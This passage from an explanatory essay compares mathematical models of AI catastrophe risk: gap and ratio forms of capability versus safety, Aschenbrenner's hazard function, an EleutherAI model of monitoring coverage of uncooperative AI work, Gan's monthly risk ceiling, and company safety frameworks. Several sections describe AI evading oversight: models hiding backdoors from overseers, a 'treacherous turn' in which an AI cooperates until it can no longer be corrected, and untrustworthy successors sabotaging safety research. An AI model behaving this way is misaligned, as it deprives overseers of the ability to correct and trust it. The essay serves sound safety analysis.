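The study is more informative about invariance, that is, whether an overseer's success depends only on the gap between its general rating and its opponent's. This holds only if general ratings translate into game ratings at the same rate for both, and the rates differ. For example, an opponent might gain two game points for each general point while an overseer gains one. If the two start evenly matched in the game and each gains 200 general points, the general gap stays the same, but the overseer falls 200 points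 behind in the game and its success rate drops from 50 to 24 percent.

In the fitted lines, overseers improve faster than their opponents in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, so a given gap in general ability becomes easier to handle as both sides get stronger. In Backdoor Code, opponents improve faster and the same gap becomes harder to handle, although the stronger models only produced more working backdoors and were no better at hiding them. Engels and colleagues expect ratings to level off once a model plays a game perfectly, as in noughts and crosses, so that a gap in general ability above that point makes no difference.

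### Does a gap of 5 always mean the same?

The gap form assigns the same risk to a world where A = 10 and S = 5 as to one where A = 1,000 and S = 995, because A − S is 5 in both.

The best defence of making risk depend on the gap is that a modeller can choose a unit of capability that makes equal gaps equally dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh's profit function suggests that they have such a unit in mind, because each unit of capability multiplies profit by the same factor. With the figures used above, moving both firms from A = 10 to A = 1,000 would multiply their profits by e^99, or about 10^43. A = 1,000 is unrealistic on that scale, and comparing A = 10 with A = 20 would be a fairer test.

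The objection is clearest if A measures something like compute, or the number of tasks that AI can do. Safety methods then cover half of what the weaker system can do and 99.5 percent of what the stronger one can do, so the two seem unlikely to be equally dangerous. But the same gap could also be more dangerous at a higher level of capability. An AI slightly beyond its developers' control may be too weak to do lasting damage at A = 10 but might be able to take over permanently at A = 30. Gan allows for this by making capability and safety separate factors in the hazard, so the modeller can decide how much danger each level of capability adds.

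A defender of the gap form could stretch the scale so that steps at high capability count for more. This would work for the hazard alone, but Fudenberg and Koh also need safety to advance along the same scale at a constant speed, and each unit to multiply profits by the same factor. There is no obvious reason why one scale should satisfy all three conditions. If it doesn't, the gap form can still describe the danger at a given moment, but the boundaries between racing and pacing would move as capability grows. Taking logarithms of both stocks, a common change of scale, turns the gap into a ratio.

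## Risk that depends on the ratio of capability to safety

In the ratio form, risk depends on capability (A) and safety (S) only through the quotient A/S. Multiplying both stocks by the same factor therefore leaves the risk unchanged. For example, a world that doubles both its capability and its safety faces the same risk as before, whatever levels it started from.

If capability (A) grows from 100 to 1,000 while safety (S) grows from 10 to 100, the ratio A/S stays at 10, but the gap A − S grows from 90 to 900. If the hazard is 0.002 × A/S per year, it stays at 2 percent a year. If it is 0.0002 × (A − S) per year, it rises from 1.8 to 18 percent. Safety would have to reach 910 to keep the gap at 90.

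The ratio form also implies that an added unit of safety reduces the hazard less when safety is already high. If the hazard is proportional to A/S, raising S from 10 to 11 cuts it by 9 percent, while raising S from 100 to 101 cuts it by 1 percent.

The ratio form doesn't need a common unit for the two stocks. A could be measured in computing power and S in years of researchers' work, because changing either unit only multiplies A/S by a constant, which the coefficient in front can absorb. But both stocks need a true zero, and many measures of AI ability lack one. Chess ratings show the problem. A player rated 2,000 is not twice as good as one rated 1,000, and adding 500 points to every rating would change the ratios between ratings without changing any predicted result. The gap form does require a common unit, but its zero can be anywhere.

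If risk depends only on the ratio of capability to safety, a weak AI with almost no safety work behind it can be as dangerous as a superhuman AI with a great deal. One remedy for this odd result is to raise the stocks of capability and safety to separate powers.

### Aschenbrenner's hazard function

The paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner began as a draft that Aschenbrenner wrote alone in 2019 and released as a working paper in 2020. It covers nuclear war, climate change and engineered pandemics as well as AI. In the notation used here, its hazard is

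λ = c × A^ε × S^(−β),

where c, ε and β are positive constants. A is the total consumption of the whole economy, standing in for dangerous technology, and S is the total output of safety goods, from pollution control to secure laboratories. (This β is separate from the exponents with the same name in other models.) Aschenbrenner uses totals instead of amounts per person because the climate, for example, responds to total emissions.

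To find how the hazard changes over time, take logarithms:

ln λ = ln c + ε ln A − β ln S.

The rate of change of a logarithm is a growth rate, so differentiating gives

growth of λ = ε × (growth of A) − β × (growth of S).

If the fractions of workers and scientists devoted to safety stay constant, consumption and safety in Aschenbrenner's model eventually grow at the same rate, G, which is growth per person plus population growth. The hazard then grows at (ε − β) × G.

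The difference ε − β is the scale effect, which determines how the hazard changes when the economy grows without changing its priorities. If ε is larger than β, growth raises the hazard even when safety keeps pace. With ε = 2 and β = 1.5, doubling both stocks raises the hazard by 41 percent.

The long-run consequences are large. The table is based on an initial hazard of 0.1 percent a year and growth of 3 percent a year in both stocks.

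| Exponents | Hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 2, β = 2.5 | Falls by 1.5% a year | About 6% over all time |
| ε = 2, β = 2 | Stays at 0.1% a year | 50% after about 690 years, eventually certain |
| ε = 2, β = 1.5 | Grows by 1.5% a year | 50% after about 160 years, eventually certain |

The hazard depends on A/S alone only when the exponents ε and β are equal, and there is no particular reason for them to be. Aschenbrenner calls their equality a knife-edge assumption and points out that earlier economists made it implicitly when they assumed that spending a constant share on safety keeps the risk constant.

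But society's priorities can change as people get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their well-being and staying alive to enjoy it becomes more valuable. In Aschenbrenner's model, society responds by moving workers and scientists into safety, so S grows faster than A. Suppose that with ε = 2 and β = 1.5, consumption growth drops to 1 percent a year and safety growth rises to 4 percent. The hazard then falls by 4 percent a year, and the probability of catastrophe over all time is about 2.5 percent, compared with 100 percent under equal growth.

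If the scale effect is moderate, the hazard rises while people are too poor to spend much on safety, and later falls. Aschenbrenner concludes that humanity may be near the peak, in a "time of perils". He also concludes that faster growth would raise the risk at first but improve the chance of long-run survival, because it would bring the safer period closer. But if the scale effect is large and research has steeply diminishing returns, even the largest feasible shift towards safety may not be enough.

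### How much these conclusions depend on the equation

Humanity's survival in this model depends heavily on two exponents, ε and β, which nobody has measured. The model assumes they never change, but both easily could. If today's safety methods are crude, ε might be 2 and β only 1, and with both stocks growing at 3 percent the hazard would also grow at 3 percent. If better methods later raised β to 3, the hazard would fall at 3 percent. Someone who measured the exponents today and assumed they were fixed would predict certain catastrophe, even though the world had a good chance of avoiding it.

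Society could also change ε by choosing what to consume. Replacing coal with solar power, for example, can make each unit of consumption less dangerous without reducing the total. The equation represents all consumption with one number, which is the same whether or not the economy makes this switch. It also leaves out the order in which technologies arrive, such as whether a vaccine platform comes before or after cheap tools for engineering viruses. The equation is therefore a weak basis for any confident claim about whether growth makes humanity safer.

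Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the precipice race paper, makes a different objection, quoted in a forum thread titled *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*. The model treats safety policy as a single worldwide decision that balances consumption against danger. A single global decision-maker would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, yet nine states have them. This objection concerns how S grows, not how the hazard depends on S. If rivalry keeps S low, the same equation gives a much bleaker forecast.

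The philosopher David Thorstad criticised the model in an earlier draft of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper. In the 2024 version, they acknowledge his criticism and say they believe the new model is robust to it. The new version has a planner restrict consumption directly, and an appendix gives more general results that don't require a particular formula. This partly answers the worry about the exponents, but the model still includes a planner.

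Trammell and Aschenbrenner also describe a case in which faster growth is disastrous. In ratio notation, let λ = 0.1 × A/S, and let safety depend only on time, with S = (1 + t)². If capability is A = (1 + t)^0.5, the hazard is 0.1/(1 + t)^1.5. The cumulative hazard over all time is 0.2, so P is about 18 percent. If technology accelerates so that A = (1 + t)^1.5, while the risk function and the path of safety stay the same, the hazard is 0.1/(1 + t)^0.5. This hazard still falls towards zero, but so slowly that the cumulative hazard grows without limit, and catastrophe is eventually certain.

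### Coverage in EleutherAI's model

A 2026 model from EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, uses a ratio for a narrower quantity, the share of AI misbehaviour that developers can detect and fix. The model is meant to predict whether AI systems that help build their own successors will mostly cooperate with human oversight.

The model classifies the work that AI systems do to build new AI as cooperative or uncooperative. Work is uncooperative if a sufficiently good later audit would flag it and it tends to produce successors that behave the same way. One system can do both kinds of work, so if it misbehaves in 5 percent of its tasks, 5 percent of its work counts as uncooperative.

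Two stocks determine how much of the uncooperative work developers can catch. The first, m, consists of monitors, audits, filters and corrected training data that cover known kinds of misbehaviour. The second, e, consists of the ways in which AI can fail without anyone noticing. (In this model, e is a stock and not the mathematical constant, so exponentials involving it appear below as exp.) Coverage is

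m/(m + e).

If m and e are equal, coverage is 50 percent. It is still 50 percent if both grow tenfold.

Coverage and the uncooperative share affect each other. Human and cooperative AI labour add to m. The stock e grows because more automation brings more ways to fail and because uncooperative labour adds to it. A larger uncooperative share therefore slows the growth of m and speeds up the growth of e. Coverage then falls, so developers intercept less uncooperative work and the share rises further. The share can settle at a stable level or keep rising until almost all AI labour is uncooperative.

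EleutherAI's central estimate starts with an uncooperative share of 5 percent and coverage of 50 percent. The uncooperative share eventually settles near 25 percent, well above EleutherAI's 10 percent threshold for high risk. The model measures time by the growth of automation, so how long this takes depends on how fast automation grows.

One can check the 25 percent figure by following 100 units of AI labour once human labour has become negligible. Of these, 25 are uncooperative and reproduce themselves. The other 75 are cooperative, but about 6 percent of what they produce turns out uncooperative by accident, which adds 4.7 units and brings the total to 29.7 before developers intervene. Coverage has fallen to about 34 percent, and because fixing a known problem takes time, developers have fixed only about 19 percent of misbehaviour. They therefore intercept 5.6 units, leaving 24.1. Some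 of the intercepted work is lost altogether, which reduces total output to about 96 units, so the uncooperative share stays at 25 percent (24.1 out of 96).

This long-run share doesn't depend on where the uncooperative share begins, because new production gradually replaces the original pool. It does depend on the rates at which the pools and stocks grow:

| Change from the central estimate | Long-run uncooperative share |
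|---|---|
| None | About 25% |
| Half as much accidental uncooperative work | Just under 10% |
| Uncooperative work reproduces about 30% less effectively | Just under 10% |
| Three times as much monitoring | Below 10% |
| Known problems fixed six times as fast | Below 10% |
| Only a tenth of misbehaviour reproduces itself | About 1.5% |

Developers can fix only the problems they have found, so even extremely fast fixing leaves the uncooperative share at about 8 percent. Slightly more pessimistic settings make almost the whole pool uncooperative. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain settings together, 35 percent of the simulated futures ended below the 10 percent threshold.

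The last row of the table is a good reason not to treat 25 percent as a forecast. EleutherAI assumes that all misbehaviour reproduces itself. It accepts that most of today's misbehaviour does so poorly, but expects this to change. If misbehaviour becomes only slightly better at reproducing itself, the modelled danger nearly disappears. The starting values are also rough. Studies by OpenAI and Google DeepMind suggest that developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5 percent of cases. EleutherAI doubles this to 5 percent by assuming coverage of 50 percent, within a plausible range of 30 to 90 percent. It also describes the 10 percent line as somewhat arbitrary.

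EleutherAI does find support for one of the formula's predictions. If e is fixed for an old AI system while m grows, newer audits should find more misbehaviour in that system. Anthropic's published reports on its models mostly show this pattern. This is some evidence that audits miss a meaningful share of misbehaviour, but only weak evidence for the formula, because any rule in which better audits catch more would predict the same pattern.

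The model also doesn't convert the uncooperative share into a probability of catastrophe. Doing so would again require choosing whether risk depends on the share of uncooperative labour or the amount. If AI labour grows a hundredfold while the uncooperative share stays at 5 percent, there is a hundred times as much uncooperative labour. This might be no more dangerous than before if the same ratio of cooperative to uncooperative labour is still enough to keep it in check. But if some fixed amount of uncooperative labour is enough to do irreversible damage, the risk can grow even while the share stays constant.

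### Why a ratio is also a gap

The gap and ratio forms look like rival theories, but one can rewrite either as the other. With a = ln A and s = ln S,

ln(A/S) = a − s, so A/S = e^(a − s).

Because a − s is the logarithm of A/S, any function of one is also a function of the other. A model based on the ratio of levels can therefore make exactly the same predictions as one based on the difference in logarithms.

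EleutherAI's coverage is an example. Dividing the top and bottom of m/(m + e) by m gives 1/(1 + e/m), and e/m equals exp(−(ln m − ln e)), so

m/(m + e) = 1/(1 + exp(−(ln m − ln e))).

This is the S-shaped logistic curve from the section on gaps, with ln m − ln e as the gap. Each doubling of m relative to e adds 0.69 to the gap. Starting from 50 percent, three doublings raise coverage to 67, 80 and then 89 percent, so each adds less than the one before. The curve is S-shaped only on a logarithmic scale; plotted against m itself, with e fixed, it is steepest at zero and flattens from there.

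The Elo formula is the same function on a logarithmic scale. A player's rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of an underlying strength, plus a constant. A lead of 400 points therefore means ten times the strength, which gives an expected score of 10/11. Chess officials state the rule in terms of rating differences, but they could instead publish strengths and state it in terms of ratios.

The hazard function that Gan uses is also both. Leaving out the part of the danger that comes from advancing to stronger models, it is

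λ = h(A) × e^(−s),

where h(A) is the monthly hazard from a model of capability A if there were no safety knowledge at all. Since s = ln S, the factor e^(−s) is simply 1/S, so λ = h(A)/S. One can also write

λ = e^(ln h(A) − s),

which depends only on the gap between the logarithm of the unprotected danger and the stock of safety knowledge.

The protection factor e^(−s) is the fraction of the danger that remains after safety work. In Gan's scenario, 18 months at full speed add 1.55 to s, which leaves 21 percent of the danger. Over those months, the total hazard would rise about 1,200-fold without any safety knowledge, from 0.0047 to 5.6 a month. With the added safety knowledge, it still rises about 255-fold, to 1.20 a month. The natural logarithm of the danger rises by 7.1 and s rises by 1.55, so the gap between them widens by about 5.5.

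The factor applies equally to the danger from running existing systems and from building stronger ones, so a discovery that halves the danger from today's AI also halves the danger from a superhuman one. This is a strong assumption, and Gan also considers the case where knowledge loses some of its value as development proceeds.

Multiplying the risk by a factor for each safeguard makes most sense if safeguards fail independently. Three independent safeguards that each stop half of all dangers leave one eighth of them. But if any AI that can get past one safeguard can get past all three, they leave one half, the same as a single safeguard would. A highly capable AI might defeat many safeguards with the same skills, so e^(−s) could seriously overstate how much protection they give together.

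The factor also never reaches zero, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's hazard is zero below the safety line. This difference comes from the shape of the curves, not from the use of a ratio instead of a gap. The condition A − S ≤ 0 is the same as A/S ≤ 1, so a function of the ratio can also have a region where the risk is zero.

### Contests, where the units are fixed

Once the units are fixed, choosing between a gap and a ratio can change a model's conclusions completely. Economists encountered this in the study of contests, such as wars, lawsuits and lobbying, where each side's effort raises its own chance of winning. In the simplest ratio form, a side that spends X against a rival's Y wins with probability X/(X + Y). Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared ratio rules with a difference rule such as

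1/(1 + e^(−0.04(X − Y))).

Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth $100. Under the difference rule, both spending nothing is an equilibrium. Each side has a 50 percent chance of winning and expects to gain $50. Spending the first dollar would raise a side's chance by only about 1 percentage point, which is worth no more than it costs. Under the ratio rule, both spending nothing is not an equilibrium, because either side could raise its chance from 50 to 100 percent by spending a penny. In equilibrium, each side spends $25 and expects a net gain of $25.

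The two rules also give different results when one side values winning more. In another of Hirshleifer's examples, one side values the prize at 400 and the other at 100. Under the difference rule, the first spends about 66, and the second spends nothing and still has a 7 percent chance of the prize. Under the ratio rule, neither side can spend nothing in equilibrium. If one side did, the other could win by spending almost nothing, and the first could then get a good chance of the prize by spending very little. In equilibrium the two sides spend 64 and 16, and the second has a 20 percent chance.

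Under the ratio rule, a side that spends nothing always loses to a rival that spends something. Similarly, in EleutherAI's formula, coverage is zero if monitoring (m) is zero and e is positive, so nobody catches any failures. A difference rule in levels would leave some coverage even without monitoring, which might be more realistic if users notice some failures by accident. It would also make neglecting safety look less dangerous.

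*Contest success functions* (Skaperdas, 1996) derives both forms from axioms, which are general properties a rule might have. As *New contest success functions* (2014) explains, the ratio form comes from requiring that the odds stay the same when every side multiplies its effort by the same factor, and the difference form from requiring that they stay the same when every side adds the same amount. The 2014 paper also characterises a family of rules between the two, so a modeler need not choose either extreme.

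Few rules satisfy both requirements. If A is greater than S, multiplying both numbers by some factor and then adding some amount to both can produce any other pair in which A is greater than S. A rule that gives the same risk after either change must therefore give all these pairs the same risk. Its result depends only on whether A is above, equal to or below S, so it amounts to the yes-or-no test in Carlsmith's toy model.

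The axioms make each assumption clear, but they don't show which one is true. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, suggest that the ratio form is popular largely because its invariance makes the mathematics convenient. They also describe a more informative way to choose a form, based on how luck affects each side's effort. One can derive rules that depend on the difference by assuming that luck adds to or subtracts from effort, and the ratio form by assuming that luck multiplies it.

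Structural engineers face a similar choice. A beam's safety margin is its strength minus the load on it, and its safety factor is its strength divided by the load. An engineer who knows the strength and load exactly can use either measure to tell whether the beam will fail, because the margin is below zero if and only if the factor is below 1.

When strength and load are uncertain, the better measure depends on whether the errors grow in proportion to them. A beam with an expected strength of 150 and an expected load of 100 has a margin of 50 and a factor of 1.5. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 10 percent of those values, the probability of failure is about 0.3 percent. Doubling the strength and load raises the margin to 100 but leaves the factor at 1.5. The probability of failure stays the same if the standard deviations also double, but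 drops to about 1 in 70 million if they remain at 15 and 10.

Keeping the margin at 50 can be dangerous when errors grow in proportion to the load and strength. A beam with a strength of 350 and a load of 300 then fails about 14 percent of the time. It has the same margin as the first beam, but the errors are now as large as the margin.

The analogous question for AI is whether developers' mistakes about capability and safety grow in proportion to capability and safety themselves. If tests of a system's abilities are usually wrong by some percentage, a fixed lead for safety becomes less reassuring as systems improve, so the ratio is a better guide to risk than the gap between safety and capability. The gap is the better guide if the mistakes stay about the same size. The answer could differ between abilities, such as programming and deceiving people.

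### Choosing the units first

Modellers of AI risk have no agreed unit for capability or safety, whereas engineers can measure strength and load in newtons and contest theorists can measure effort in money. Until modellers choose units for capability and safety, the question of whether risk depends on their gap or their ratio has no definite meaning. One modeller's capability index may be the logarithm of another's, so two modellers who seem to disagree about the risk function may only be labelling the same levels of capability differently.

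Fixing the units also means deciding how the stocks grow. If A again starts at 100 and S at 10, and each rises by 10 a year, then after nine years A is 190 and S is 100. The gap is still 90, but the ratio has fallen from 10 to 1.9, so a modeller using the ratio would conclude that the world had become much safer. If both stocks instead doubled every year, the ratio would stay at 10 but the gap would grow, so only a modeller using the gap would conclude that the danger had increased.

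## A required level of safety that rises with capability

A modeller can also choose the largest acceptable risk and use the risk function to find how much safety each level of capability needs. The required safety level, R(A), is the smallest S that keeps risk within that limit when capability is A. Developers meet the requirement as long as S ≥ R(A).

Each of the earlier forms implies a required level of safety, R. If risk depends on safety alone, R is the same at every level of capability. In the gap form, limiting risk means limiting how far capability exceeds safety, so R rises by one unit for each extra unit of capability. In the ratio form, R is proportional to A. In Aschenbrenner's model, where the hazard is proportional to A^ε × S^(−β), R is proportional to A^(ε/β). With ε = 2 and β = 1.5, each doubling of capability multiplies the required safety by about 2.5.

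A stricter limit raises R at every level of capability. R therefore depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, as well as on the technology.

### Can steady safety growth keep up?

Suppose that capability, A, starts at 1 and doubles every year. Safety, S, starts at 10 and the required level starts at 1, so developers begin with ten times the safety they need. The table compares two kinds of steady growth in safety.

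| Requirement | Safety rises by 10 units a year | Safety doubles every year |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: R = 1 | Always met | Always met |
| Proportional: R = A | Met for about 6.2 years | Always met |
| Faster than proportional: R = A² | Met for about 2.6 years | Met for about 3.3 years |

Safety that grows steadily will eventually meet a fixed requirement and stay above it, even if it starts below. If the requirement is proportional to capability, safety has to grow by at least the same percentage as capability, so when capability doubles every year, adding a fixed amount of safety each year eventually falls short. If the requirement is the square of capability (A²), it quadruples every year, and even doubling safety every year eventually falls short.

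In general, if R is proportional to A^n, safety must grow n times as fast as capability in percentage terms. If it grows more slowly, a large head start only postpones the failure. In the bottom right cell of the table, raising the initial margin from 10 times to 100 times the requirement extends the safe period from 3.3 years to 6.6. Halving the growth rate of capability while safety still doubled every year would work better, because A² would then also double every year and safety would keep up indefinitely.

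### The requirement behind a monthly ceiling

Gan derives such a requirement from a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap the existential risk that each frontier company may create, for example at 1 percent a month. Outside assessors would estimate the risk. Gan's scenario has three companies and a combined cap of c = 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6 percent for each company.

Operating a model of capability A creates a monthly hazard of h(A) × e^(−s), the unprotected danger times the protection factor. Advancing to stronger models can only add to this, so the total hazard satisfies

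λ ≥ h(A) × e^(−s).

If λ may not exceed c, then h(A) × e^(−s) may not exceed c either. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

s ≥ ln(h(A)/c).

In levels, the condition is S ≥ h(A)/c, so the required safety is proportional to the unprotected danger, h(A). If h(A) is below the ceiling c, no safety knowledge is required.

Under Gan's formulas, the required safety level s is zero until capability reaches about 0.3 on an index from 0 to 1, which takes a lab at full speed about 12 months. The required s rises to about 1.4 in month 15, at the midpoint of the index, and to about 4.05 in month 18, at the end. The last figure is the natural log of 57, because the final model's unprotected hazard of 2.82 a month is about 57 times the ceiling. Reaching the ceiling takes 5.8 halvings of the hazard, nearly four of which become necessary in the last three months.

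Safety research can't go that fast. If the lab moved all its compute into safety research, instead of the usual 5 percent, that research would have 20 times as much compute, but Gan assumes that learning would rise only 2.74-fold, from 0.086 to 0.236 a month. Half of the usual learning comes from sources that need no dedicated compute, such as studying deployed models, and the other half has diminishing returns as compute is added. At the maximum rate, one halving takes 2.9 months, so the lab has to do most of the research before the dangerous models arrive.

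The full 5.8 halvings take at least 17.2 months. Gan allows 30 months for development: 18 months at full speed plus a one-year delay, which is roughly how long a rival would need to catch up if the leading companies stopped. The research therefore fits, but only if it is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At that level the minimum rises to 30 months, and below it no policy can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline.

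Because the requirement is logarithmic, the minimum time rises slowly as the ceiling is lowered. A ceiling ten times lower adds about 10 months, bringing the minimum to 27 months, which is still within the deadline. But research would then have to be at least 0.9 times as productive as fitted, which leaves much less room for error. A regulator who can't rule out that research is half as productive as fitted can't promise a combined ceiling below about 0.08 a month.

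A regulator could instead enforce the ceiling and extend the deadline. In Gan's simulations, a lab that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling finishes development within the year's delay at the fitted research productivity. It needs a delay of 25 months at half that productivity and 52 months at a quarter. With fixed pauses or fixed shares of compute, the dates stay the same and the risk depends on how productive the research turns out to be.

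Monthly hazards add up, so a hazard that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would still give a 77 percent probability of catastrophe. Limiting the total risk to less than that would require a lower hazard for at least part of that time.

### Learn, then replay

A productivity of 0.57 is necessary to keep both promises, but it isn't sufficient. The calculation assumes that the lab spends all its compute on safety research for the full 30 months, which leaves none for developing AI. It includes the danger of operating the final model but not of creating it. It also checks the hazard only at the end, although a lab could exceed the ceiling earlier, and later research can't undo that.

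Gan's "learn-then-replay" policy shows how close a workable plan can come to this bound. For the first year, the lab puts all its compute into safety research, and capability does not increase. It then follows the full-speed development path one year late. Because compute doubles every six months in the scenario, the lab has four times as much at each point on the path as it would have had without the delay. Capability research that would have taken half of its compute now takes an eighth, and the rest goes to safety research. Customers get nothing until development ends in month 30.

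Under this plan, the lab can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as fitted, 21 percent above the bound of 0.57. Most of the difference comes from the danger of advancing to stronger models. At the last milestone, this danger is as large as the danger of operating the model, so the total hazard is twice the hazard included in the bound. The lab must halve the hazard once more, which raises the required s by 17 percent, from 4.05 to 4.74. The other 3 percent or so comes from the compute used for development, which slows the lab's learning during those 18 months from 2.74 to 2.59 times the usual rate.

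At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full speed at the fitted productivity. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of the value over the first two. A milder version keeps safety research at 5 percent of compute during development, and customers lose 4.7 percent over five years. But it needs a productivity of 1.08, which is more than the fitted value, so it exceeds the ceiling if the scenario's estimate is right. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least the fitted value, the plan of this type with the smallest loss would start with 7.5 months of learning, and customers would lose 4.1 percent.

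Learning first works well here because early safety knowledge keeps its full value. If half of it lost its value during development, the plan would need 2.2 times the lower-bound productivity, instead of 1.21 times. If safety research became three times as productive by the end of development, the plan would need 2.9 times the lower bound, because the bound would then be calculated using the higher rate from the start. Gan points out that the lower bound is loose in both cases, so the gap between this plan and the best possible one may be smaller than these figures.

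A pause can also come too early if knowledge fades. Gan considers a case in which half the knowledge fades and research becomes three times as productive, with a ceiling of 0.15 a month. A 12-month pause then keeps the lab within the ceiling only if it begins between months 13.5 and 15.8. If it begins earlier, too little of the knowledge survives to protect the final models, and if it begins later, the lab has already exceeded the ceiling.

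### Does the requirement jump?

In Gan's scenario, the required level of safety rises steeply but without sudden jumps. Some writers expect a jump once AI can outwit its overseers. Until then, overseers can check an AI's work, notice when it deceives them and retrain it. After that, an AI might pass every test while pursuing its own goals, so tests, monitoring and human feedback could all lose much of their value at about the same level of capability.

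Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) calls one version of this a "treacherous turn". A weak AI with the wrong goals has reason to cooperate, because its developers would otherwise correct it or shut it down, and it stops cooperating once they no longer can. Good behaviour by weaker systems is then poor evidence about stronger ones. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a related argument, which he calls the "sharp left turn", in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects an AI's abilities to carry over to new kinds of problems much better than its alignment does, so alignment methods that seemed to work would fail as its abilities grew rapidly. This could happen even if the AI had not been hiding anything beforehand.

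Gan's figures give an idea of how a jump could affect a lab. Suppose a lab has just reached s = 4.05 and the methods providing half of this protection stop working. Its s falls to about 2.02, and the hazard becomes about 7.6 times as high. Rebuilding the lost protection would take 8.6 months if all compute went to safety research. In practice it could take longer, because researchers would have to find methods that work on an AI able to mislead them about the results.

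The opposing argument is that each generation of AI can help secure the next, so the required level of safety never rises far above what developers can achieve. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs this argument from writings by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike, without fully endorsing it. Building an AI that helps with alignment research should be much easier than solving alignment, and checking such research should be easier than doing it. If today's models are safe enough to use, they can help build slightly better assistants that are also safe enough, and those can help build the next ones. Altman adds that a slower takeoff gives people more time to work out safety by experiment.

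One can write this as a limit on the size of each step. Suppose a trustworthy AI of capability A can help secure a successor of capability up to m × A. If m is 1.5, developers can meet the safety requirement at each step from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25 and onwards, but a direct jump from 1 to 2.25 would be unsafe. This is why *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff* describes sudden gains in capability as so dangerous. But gradual progress is enough only if m stays above 1. If m falls to 1 at the point where AI can fool its overseers, even a very small step beyond that point is unsafe, however slowly developers approach it.

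Small steps also mean more handovers from one generation to the next. If each handover has a 1 percent chance of producing an untrustworthy successor that nobody detects, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over ten handovers and 39 percent over fifty. Doubling the number of steps therefore lowers the total risk only if a step half as large is less than half as risky. An untrustworthy model might also sabotage the safety research developers assign it, so one failure could make later ones more likely.

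It is also hard to tell how large the steps in capability are. Chess-style ratings of language models have risen fairly steadily, while the length of the tasks that models can complete has grown exponentially. The two trends are compatible because such ratings are logarithmic, but the gap between successive models looks roughly constant on the first measure and growing on the second.

So far, developers have been able to use existing models to help train and monitor new ones, which supports the smooth view for AI that people can still check. It is much weaker evidence about AI that people can't check, since both sides expect this to go fairly well before that point. Engels and colleagues estimated low success rates for weaker models overseeing much stronger ones, which counts somewhat against the smooth view, but its supporters want to keep the gaps between models small. Anthropic seems to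 take the possibility of a jump seriously, since its *Risk Report* (2026) lists, among the limitations of its analysis, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

A modeller should probably try both a smooth rise in required safety and a sudden jump. With a smooth rise, extra time for research is useful at almost any stage. With a jump, time spent on methods that will stop working is largely wasted, and it matters much more whether developers can stop before the jump.

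### Company safety frameworks as steps

Most frontier AI companies already use something like R(A). Their safety frameworks define capability thresholds, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards. The required level of safety therefore rises in a step at each threshold and stays flat in between. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) cites a METR review of twelve company policies, which found that nine had capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

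OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two main capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to deploy the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal.

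In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra was Critical in cybersecurity. It said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A lab would obey Gan's ceiling in the same way, by slowing capability until safety catches up, except that OpenAI judges its own compliance.

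The steps are changing. OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*), and its new monitoring added about 20 percent in compute overhead. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, also ties safeguards to how the company is using a model. Researchers keep models in contained environments, use by staff requires alignment tests and close monitoring, and public release requires protection against large-scale misuse. The same A can therefore require different safeguards at different stages.

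Anthropic's safety policy was stricter at first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version, in 2023, matched each capability level with required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The May 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed Anthropic to deploy a model beyond a threshold only with the next level of safeguards. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to include published safety goals and reports that quantify the risk from all its deployed models. An April update by Anthropic (2026) clarified that the company remains free to pause even when the policy doesn't require it.

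Anthropic still has capability thresholds, but it can be hard to tell when a model has crossed one. One threshold is the point at which AI doubles the pace of progress in AI capabilities. In February, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out an earlier version of this threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of November 10 in which the company determined that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. That statement is consistent with the filing, which is about where the company's research is heading rather than about a single model.

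If the safety requirement rises in steps, the required safeguards stay the same between two thresholds while the danger grows. In Gan's scenario, the unprotected hazard rises about 14-fold over the upper half of the capability index. If a single step covered that whole range and its safeguards were only just strong enough for the midpoint, the final model's hazard would be about 14 times the ceiling. To keep the hazard below the ceiling throughout, the step would have to require s = 4.05 from the midpoint on, although a smooth rule would require only 1.4 at the midpoint. Companies can reduce this problem by adding more steps, but they then have to measure capability more precisely.

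Developers also have to test often enough not to pass a threshold unnoticed. An early version of Anthropic's policy included a sixfold "scaling buffer", a margin meant to prevent this. In a 2024 review, Anthropic found that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the buffer, and that it could not confidently predict such margins with its techniques. It considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

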